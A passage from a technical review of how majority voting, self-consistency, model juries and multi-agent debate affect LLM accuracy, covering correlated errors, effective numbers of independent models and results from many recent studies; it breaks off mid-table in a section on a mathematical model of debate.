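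These conditions differ from Theorem 2 in Chen and colleagues' preprint. The theorem implies that accuracy in the top row should keep rising as votes are added, but the paper's own simulation with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.40 shows it rising and then falling. The proof takes R to be greater than 1 whenever p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1. For these two accuracies, the sum is 1.25 but R is 0.1275/0.24, or 0.53. The formula for the best number of votes is still correct, but its condition needs the same correction.

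Real tests contain more than two levels of difficulty, which makes the curve harder to predict. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five sets of questions on which one call is right 75% of the time. With more votes, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls quickly on another and rises slowly on a third. On the fourth it falls and then rises, and on the fifth it rises and then falls. The accuracy of a single call is therefore a poor predictor of how voting will affect accuracy.

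Liu also proves that five graded answers per question are enough to work out the accuracy of a vote among up to five answers, but in general not among more, however many questions there are. Chen and colleagues predicted accuracy for up to 100 votes from results with one to five, with a typical error of one percentage point or less, but only on simulated questions with exactly two levels of difficulty. The safest way to find the accuracy of 40 votes on a real test is to measure it with 40.

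### How often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer

Hard questions matter most when they are common and the votes on them are not visibly split. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the most extreme cases, where a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and also when randomness is switched off. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of fully consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these consistent errors, or worse, which is almost unavoidable because the samples don't disagree.

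Partial agreement is also a weak sign of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. Each participant collected 50 answers per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME. The rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and tests. The largest model, GPT-4.1, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

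The 48% figure has several limitations. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, although Ding later found the same high agreement in a smaller run with a fixed version. The prompts for GPT-4.1 also did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When participants asked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% without that instruction. Some of the agreement may also reflect a tendency to choose certain answer letters. After Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was right 29% of the time instead of 50%, though both figures are imprecise with so few questions.

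Ding's check on newer models was small, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions, but it found a similar pattern. Answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) agreed with each other more than those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the majority answer was correct slightly less often, 58% of the time compared with 63%. When at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time for Opus and 20% for Sonnet.

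In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that these wrong majorities mostly arise as Chen and colleagues' model assumes, from independent draws with a fixed preference for each question. They estimated each question's preferred answers from some runs and simulated independent votes for another. In Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59–78% for AIME. In new runs with five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. The remainder for GPT-4.1 may come from the participants' different prompts, since the open-weight models all ran under one fixed procedure.

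How far a user can trust high agreement depends on how often the model is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a paper by Zhang and others in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. Of the errors, 60% had at least 80% consistency across rewordings of the question, so these consistent errors made up about 6% of all answers. If four in five of the correct answers were equally consistent, about 8% of the consistent answers would be wrong, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

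### Most questions get worse, but the average improves

Bahuguna's own experiment measured how many individual questions voting harms. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be correct than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

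The two results are compatible because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60 if the correct answer is its most common one. Voting "backfires" on most questions here because most of them are hard for these models. This doesn't mean that a user should prefer a single answer, since nobody knows in advance which questions are hard. The average gain is also uncertain, because Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the pattern. Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing among four options.

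Choosing the best number of votes for each question would make accuracy roughly 10 to 14 points higher than with single answers. Bahuguna tried to capture that gain with a rule that draws eight answers, accepts the most common one if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise takes the full vote. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always taking the full vote, and used 63% and 71% as many samples, respectively.

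The rule's design would lead us to expect this. When eight answers mostly agree, the full vote will usually choose the same one, right or wrong. When they disagree, the rule adds votes whether or not the leading answer is correct. For Qwen, majorities with at least 75% agreement were right 52.5% of the time, and those between 50% and 75% were right 27.7% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 33.3%, too close to tell apart with so few questions. Agreement is more useful for saving calls, as Ding also found with a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed. That rule used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

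### Models that reason before answering

Bahuguna could not afford to test reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models from 2025 that have a setting to switch reasoning on or off. The study compared each model's performance with reasoning on and off across five mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests, with the model generating eight answers per question.

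Reasoning made wrong answers to the same question match more often in all ten comparisons. On the mathematics test MATH-500, for example, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. A wrong answer is harder to outvote when it accounts for most of the errors, so reasoning should make voting less useful.

But the models were also wrong less often when they reasoned. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500, the eight models in the wider study gained about a quarter of the possible improvement from voting, whether they reasoned or not. The rise-and-fall pattern should therefore matter less for a strong model on an ordinary test, and more on questions hard enough that its most common answer is often wrong.

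Repeated voting has made newer models more accurate as judges. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether a research report or a record of programming work met a stated requirement. These are yes-or-no decisions, as in the calculation above. In tests of six models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from 2026, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and accuracy changed little after that.

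### What weights and filters can repair

Votes can be weighted by the model's confidence in each answer. If a model were more confident in its correct answers, this could overturn a wrong majority. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

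Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. Even when a Qwen2.5-7B answer disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely letter. Correct answers came with slightly higher confidence across different questions, but Bahuguna detected no difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting.

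The length of a chain of thought may be a better guide to whether its answer is correct. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) gives shorter chains more weight because longer ones are more often wrong. It reports consistent gains over plain voting across 11 models and eight datasets. The method adjusts its weights by treating each majority answer as correct, so it learns from wrong labels on hard questions. It can still help if length and correctness are related on most other questions. Althoubi's negative result shows that weighting does not always improve on plain voting, but it came from different weighting methods, so it does not refute this result.

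Filtering out answers before the vote can turn a hard question into an easy one. For the AVeriTeC claim where 34% of answers were correct and 56% gave the leading wrong answer, the filter must pass correct answers more than 1.65 times (56/34) as often as that wrong answer. If it passes 90% of the correct answers, it has to reject at least 45% of the leading wrong ones. This is difficult when the filter is the same model, which may approve the wrong answer for the same reason that it keeps giving it. A filter that favours the wrong answer can also turn an easy question into a hard one.

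Filtering, like selection, cannot exceed the at-least-one-correct bound. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open reasoning models of 2025: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases and the bound was 87.7%, so a perfect filter could have added 9.3 points. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so no filter could have corrected most of the wrong majorities.

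Ma and Zhang also drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. With ordinary reasoning, this changed very few answers when five or six had to agree, and none when seven or eight did. The results were better when the model wrote eight programs and a computer ran them. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none, while requiring only five corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. Both methods added eight responses, so the number of extra attempts doesn't explain the difference. The programs can still agree on a wrong answer, because the model can translate the problem into code incorrectly and get the same wrong result several times.

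## Thirty copies of one model and four different models: how many count as independent

When members of a group fail on the same questions, each extra vote adds little information. Error correlation measures this overlap. Suppose two members are each wrong on 40% of the questions in a test. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16% of the questions, and the correlation would be 0. If they always failed together, both would be wrong on 40%, and the correlation would be 1. If both were wrong on 28%, halfway between 16% and 40%, the correlation would be 0.5.

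The effective number of members turns this correlation into a head count. For N members with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where a sample of similar people provides less information than an equally large sample of unrelated people. It is based on the variance of the share of members that are correct, which is p(1 − p)/N for N independent members of accuracy p. A correlation of ρ between members multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing N by that factor.

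| Correlation | 5 members | 10 members | 30 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Thirty members with a correlation of 0.57 therefore carry as much information as 1.7 independent members, and thirty with a correlation of 0.3 carry as much as 3.1. The last column shows 1/ρ. Adding members cannot raise the equivalent number of independent members above this limit unless the correlation falls as the group grows.

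### Thirty copies in a debate

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured the effective number in groups of 1 to 30. Most groups were copies of a single small model from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B). The tests were MMLU-Hard (724 four-option questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic), GSM-Hard (1,017 word problems with numerical answers) and GPQA Diamond. In the debates, every member read all the others' answers and revised its own twice before the vote.

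The researchers let the correlation depend on group size, as c × N^(−β). Here c sets how alike the members are, and β how quickly the likeness fades as the group grows. The effective number becomes

N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)),

and its behaviour in large groups depends on β:

- If β is 0, the effective number levels off at 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but ever more slowly relative to the group. With β at 0.25, doubling a large group raises it by about 19%.
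- If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the group.

None of the 44 configurations that Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted came near the third regime. Under debate, copies of Qwen2.5-7B had a β of about 0 on all three tests, with ceilings of 1.2 on MMLU-Hard and GPQA and just under 1.8 on GSM-Hard. With 30 members, the measured values were 1.12, 1.15 and 1.79. On GSM-Hard, thirty copies that revised without seeing one another's answers reached 6.1, so debate reduced the variety of answers on that test.

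On MMLU-Hard, the copies already agreed almost completely in the first round, so debate can't be the cause of the low ceiling. Their pairwise agreement was 0.97 before the debate and 0.94 after it, where 1 is unanimity. Fairly low sampling randomness and the instruction to answer first and explain afterwards both encouraged this agreement. The instruction also kept the models from working a problem out before answering. Qwen2.5-7B alone solved only 10% of GSM-Hard under these conditions.

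Stronger models had even lower ceilings. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-32B counted as 1.03 to 1.24 members. Five copies of Qwen3-8B counted as 1.02. Qwen3-8B is a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, and it scored 87.2% alone on MMLU-Hard. But agreement on correct answers also lowers this measure. Copies of a model that was always right would count as exactly one member, so these figures don't show that copies of stronger models share more errors.

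### Varied answers and independent errors

These head counts measure the variety of a group's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna compute the entropy of the answers in bits and raise 2 to that power. Thirty identical answers give 1, an even split between two answers gives 2, and thirty different answers give 30. In the last case at least 29 members are wrong, so a group can have a high count even when almost all its answers are wrong.

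On multiple-choice tests, variety and error correlation gave similar results, because there are only four answers to choose from. On GSM-Hard, the thirty Qwen copies that revised alone counted as 6.1 effective members by variety but only 1.4 by error correlation, which was 0.69. After debate, the counts were 1.8 by variety and 1.1 by error correlation. Most of the extra variety among the copies that revised alone consisted of different wrong numbers, and it did little for accuracy. They scored 28.2% and the debaters scored 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

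### Why separate samples still have correlated errors

Bertalanič and Fortuna's fit for self-consistency gives a correlation, c, of 0.93 on MMLU-Hard and 0.86 on GPQA, so thirty separate samples count as 1.1 and 1.2 independent samples, respectively. But they also state that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, which would make thirty samples count as thirty.

The two statements use different meanings of correlation. The samples are independent on any one question, because if we already know how often the model gets that question right, a wrong first sample doesn't help predict the second. Across a whole test, they are correlated, because a wrong first sample suggests that the question is hard and so the second is more likely to be wrong too.

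This effect was large in the test from the previous section that peaked at five votes. A single call was right 85% of the time on the easy 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The variance in accuracy between questions is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.0486. Dividing it by 0.67 × 0.33, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, gives a correlation of 0.22. Thirty samples then count as 4.1, even though none influenced another. Zero correlation is therefore correct for a fixed question, but the conclusion that thirty samples count as thirty is wrong by the paper's own measure.

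Researchers can separate the effect of shared difficulty from members' influence on one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated each question's difficulty from first-round accuracy, then recalculated the correlation between members after debate, adjusting for it. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.74 on MMLU-Hard and from 0.91 to about 0.5 on GPQA. The remaining correlation reflects members copying or persuading one another. The method is fragile, however, because on GSM-Hard it produced impossible correlations above 1, and they left that test out.

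The same example shows why the effective number cannot replace a measurement of accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate a group's accuracy by treating it as a smaller group of independent voters, each with the average accuracy. In the example, 21 votes count as 3.9 effective members, which gives an estimate of about 76%. The true accuracy is 67%, because the average does not reflect the losses on hard questions. In their own debates among copies, the estimates were off by at most 1.4 points on average, but the error reached 7.2 points for mixed groups.

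### Small pilots and mixed families

A small trial can help show whether a large group is worth running. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to groups of two, three and five copies, then used it to forecast the effective number for groups of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard, the forecast for thirty members was 1.72 and the measured value was 1.79. The older formula, which uses a constant correlation, did nearly as well, with errors of 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1%, so the exponent β matters mainly where variety keeps growing. Because both formulas forecast only variety, a pilot can indicate that more copies will add little, but not that they will improve the answers.

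For groups that mixed the three model families in equal parts, the error was 27%. This weakens the paper's main practical advice, that mixing families is the way to raise the ceiling. Compared with Qwen copies alone, the fitted ceilings rose from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.74 to 2.85 on GSM-Hard and from 1.24 to 1.80 on GPQA. The values measured with thirty debating members were much lower:

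| Test | Qwen copies | Llama copies | Ministral copies | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The mixed group gave more varied answers than copies of Qwen or Llama, but less varied ones than copies of Ministral on all three tests. If the researchers had chosen Ministral as the baseline, mixing would have appeared to reduce variety. The mixed groups answered only about 200 questions per test, so the small differences are weak evidence.

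More variety did not reliably improve accuracy either. The mixed group scored higher than the Qwen copies on GSM-Hard (32.0% vs. 26.4%) but lower on GPQA (30.3% vs. 31.8%) and MMLU-Hard (44.5% vs. 57.9%). Part of the 13-point loss on MMLU-Hard may come from the smaller set of questions, but we would also expect such a loss if weaker members outvoted the better one.

### A jury that never sees the candidates

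The case for mixing models looks much stronger in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, then served as jurors. Each solved the same problem once without seeing the candidates or the other jurors' work. The protocol returned the candidate whose answer matched the most jurors' answers, and it broke ties in favor of the answer more common among the candidates. For comparison, self-consistency chose the most common answer among the same 12 candidates.

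| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Jury | At-least-one-correct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, the jury solved 17 problems and self-consistency solved 11, a gain of 20 points. Since the jury reached the bound, it solved every problem that self-consistency did. If neither method were better, all six differences would favour the jury one time in 64, so this is decent evidence that the jury helped, but a poor estimate of how much. The gain on GPQA is five questions, which is not statistically significant. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is the most reliable result. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead,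 the jury gained 20 points on AIME 2024, 4.8 on OlympiadBench and 6.6 on GPQA, and nothing on AIME 2025.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, the jury's choices scored only 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9% alone. Grading may account for some of the difference. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which four models all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the six answers were correct, but the grading program did not recognise their phrasing.

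The fixed pool isolates the value of the jurors' agreement but also limits what strong jurors can contribute. Liu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as jurors. They again reached 56.7% on AIME 2024, because no candidate was correct on the other problems. When the same three models and Qwen3-235B answered directly and voted, they scored 90%. Anyone with access to such models would do better to use their own answers than to have them pick among Qwen's.

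The comparison with self-consistency also leaves out the best member's own score. Liu acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. In the original four-model group, a direct vote scored 70% on AIME 2024. Removing either Claude or Kimi lowered accuracy to 50%, while removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. On programming tasks, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs, the four-model group passed 90.9% and its best member passed 93.3%.

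### A formula for shared errors

Liu also gives a formula for the worst outcome of a vote, in which every member agrees on the same wrong answer. It needs the members' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the share s of wrong answers that fall on the most tempting wrong option. The model assumes that questions vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose spread reproduces the measured correlation. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M members are wrong is the product of

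((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1,

and the probability that they also agree is that product times s^M.

For four members with 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.19, so all four are wrong on 19% of questions. Independent members would all be wrong on only 2.6%. If half of all wrong answers fall on the tempting option, all four choose it on 0.19 × 0.5⁴ = 1.2% of questions. If 80% do, all four choose it on 7.8%. The members can therefore often all be wrong on the same question but rarely all give the same wrong answer, as long as their wrong answers are scattered.

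The measured rate of unanimous wrong answers was 0 on both AIME tests, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options. The formula predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro because it assumes a single tempting wrong option. Liu replaced s with measured shares for several wrong options, lowering the prediction to 15.5%. Predictions of the vote's accuracy were off by 2.8 points on average, but by ten on AIME 2025. Liu calls the law parameter-free because nothing is fitted to the vote's results, but its inputs must come from questions with known answers, which can also be used to measure the vote directly.

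Where such shared errors were rare, unanimous agreement among different models was a good sign that the answer was right. On MATH-500, the four models all agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they all agreed on only 13% of the questions and were right on 77% of those.

### Copies and different models at equal accuracy

A group of different models may beat copies of one model simply because its members are more accurate. To test this, Liu compared groups of two to four distinct models with same-sized groups of samples from one model, averaged over the same four models so that member accuracy matched. On AIME 2024, the distinct models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the advantage almost disappeared, with differences between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

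The error correlations show a similar pattern. Averaged over five tests, the correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different companies. By the formula for the effective number, four members count as 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent members, respectively. The difference was by far the largest on AIME 2024, where the correlation was 0.76 between samples of one model and 0.41 between models from different companies. On three of the five tests, errors were slightly less correlated between Qwen models of different sizes than between models from different companies, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee more independent errors.

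Because of the averaging, Liu's test compares a mixed group with copies of a typical member, not with copies of the best one. A user who knows which member is best could sample it repeatedly, and copies of an above-average model may beat the mixture.

### How often different models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, without putting them in groups. It used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often their wrong answers matched on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random wrong choices would match 12.7% of the time, and 60% on HELM, where they would match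 33% of the time.

Some wrong options attract anyone who doesn't know the answer, so agreement above chance does not prove that the models learned the same mistake from the same text. The agreement still matters for voting, which works best when wrong votes are scattered. Some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Adding one of them to a group that already included the other would have contributed almost nothing.

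Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models most often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, this match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for these factors. On HELM, the rate was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the corresponding rise was only from 40% to 45%.

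Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divide by the most that could remain:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

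Take two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions. By chance they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.36. Two models with 60% accuracy would agree on 41.3% by chance, and if they actually agree on 62%, their similarity is 0.35. The overlap is about the same in both pairs, although the raw agreement differs by 26 points. (The published measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, but the principle is the same.)

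Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. On both of their tests, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Faulty answer keys are a possible explanation that deserves more attention. If the key to a question is wrong, capable models will agree on the correct answer and be marked as sharing an error. Such questions make up a growing part of the recorded errors as models improve.

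Newer measurements also suggest that strong models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), model judges chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test with known correct choices. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding a weaker judge with such a low correlation helps only if that judge is accurate enough, because a judge that guessed at random would also have a correlation near zero with all the others.

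The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three counted as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who face the same problem.

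### Questions that every member gets wrong

The effective number is calculated only from correlations between pairs of members, so it can miss how often the whole group is wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined a pool of 15 leading models. Their average error correlation was 0.46 on a set of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, so they counted as 2.0 and 2.4 independent members. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the first set and 3.0% of the second, while a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 0.11% and 0.50%. The counts are small, 16 questions out of 480 and 6 out of 200, but the gap remained when the pool contained only one model per company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same pattern in nine model judges, which counted as 2.2 independent members. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared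 with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

When copies of one model vote, most of the failures can come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers per question from the very small Qwen3-1.7B and split them into 16 groups of eight, with each group casting one vote. The majority was right on 40.7% of MMLU-Pro questions. At least one group was right on 44.7%, so all 16 were wrong on the other 55.3%.

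At least one member of a group is usually right more often when the models are different than when they are copies of one model, but a vote may not select the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote scored 84.3%, below the best member's 90.5%, so on at least 6.2% of the questions the best member was right and the others outvoted it. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's result to correlated errors, but these are only part of the explanation, because the vote would have matched the best member if all 15 models had made exactly the same errors. It fell short because other members shared mistakes that the best one avoided.

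A vote can be more accurate than its best member even when the effective number of independent members is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, made from several models and prompts, to check labels for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges counted as 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still more accurate than every judge in it.

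## Five copies of one model: debate compared with a vote

Copies of one model share many mistakes, which limits how much a vote among them can improve accuracy. Debate could improve it more if a copy found its own mistake by reading another copy's reasoning. Choi and colleagues tested this on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using groups of five copies of the same model. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with debates that continued from those answers for two, three or five rounds.

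The seven tests were 100 sums of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f, 300 grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), 272 questions on professional medicine, 126 questions on formal logic, 300 sentence completions (HellaSwag), 300 common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and 300 pairs of chatbot replies (HH-RLHF). For each pair of replies, the model had to pick the one that people preferred.

The debates had three layouts. In the open layout, every copy read the answers of all the others. In the sparse layout, it read only those of its neighbours in a ring. In the central layout, one copy read everything and wrote the group's updated answer. The average accuracy over the seven tests, in per cent, was:

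| Layout | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Central | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

A single answer averaged 72.1% for Qwen and 62.0% for Llama, while the vote averaged 76.9% and 72.4%. No debate matched the vote. Llama's two-round open debate scored 7.3 points higher than a single answer, but the vote scored 10.4 points higher without any discussion.

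### Qwen lost on arithmetic and broke even elsewhere

The averages hide a large difference between tests. These are the scores for the vote and for two rounds of open debate:

| Test | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
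| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |

For Qwen, the vote's overall lead comes entirely from the two arithmetic tests, where it was ahead by 14 points on average. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Debate's lead there, 16 more correct answers out of 1,298, is uncertain because the paper gives two formal-logic scores for the same debate, 55.6% and 52.4%, and the lower one would halve the lead. After three rounds, debate and the vote were level on these five tests, and after five rounds the vote was slightly ahead. For Llama, the vote won on both arithmetic tests and also averaged higher on the other five, with 66.1% to debate's 64.7%.

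On the sums, a single Qwen answer was right 81.4% of the time, but the average copy was right only 54.0% of the time after one round of debate and 48.8% after two. The vote after two rounds still reached 76%. The wrong answers must have been scattered, or some of them unreadable, because the vote would have been about as inaccurate as the average copy if the copies had persuaded one another of the same wrong answers. Choi and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens and had a program read the answer from a fixed format at the end, so a copy that wrote too much about its peers' answers would have lost its vote. This may explain part of the drop in average accuracy.

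Whether debate or the vote scores higher can depend on how a program reads the answers. When Choi and colleagues scored the GSM8K answers with the rules Du and colleagues used in 2023, debate got 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. With the fixed format, debate got 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore have come from correct answers that the scoring program missed.

The gap between voting and debate on arithmetic was also much smaller in stronger models. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two-round open debate scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, debate scored about one point lower than the vote on the sums and less than one point higher on CommonsenseQA.

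### A model in which debate leaves the average copy where it was

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. It has four premises:

- Each copy holds a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
- All copies start with the same weights.
- Every copy sees all the answers, including its own.
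- For each answer it sees, a copy adds one to the weight of that answer.

(In the paper, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution. A copy first draws a set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer from those probabilities, which gives the same chances.)

Let w be the weight on the right answer, W the total weight and N the number of copies. If c of the N answers are right, every copy's new belief in the right answer is (w + c) / (W + N). On average, c is N × w/W, so the expected new belief is w/W, the same as the old one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, the belief can rise or fall at each step but has no tendency in either direction.

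Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.6. The copies answer, see all five answers and add them to their weights, which then total 10. What happens next depends on how many of the first answers were right:

| Right first answers | Probability | New belief | Immediate vote | Vote after one round is right |
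|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | wrong | 16.3% |
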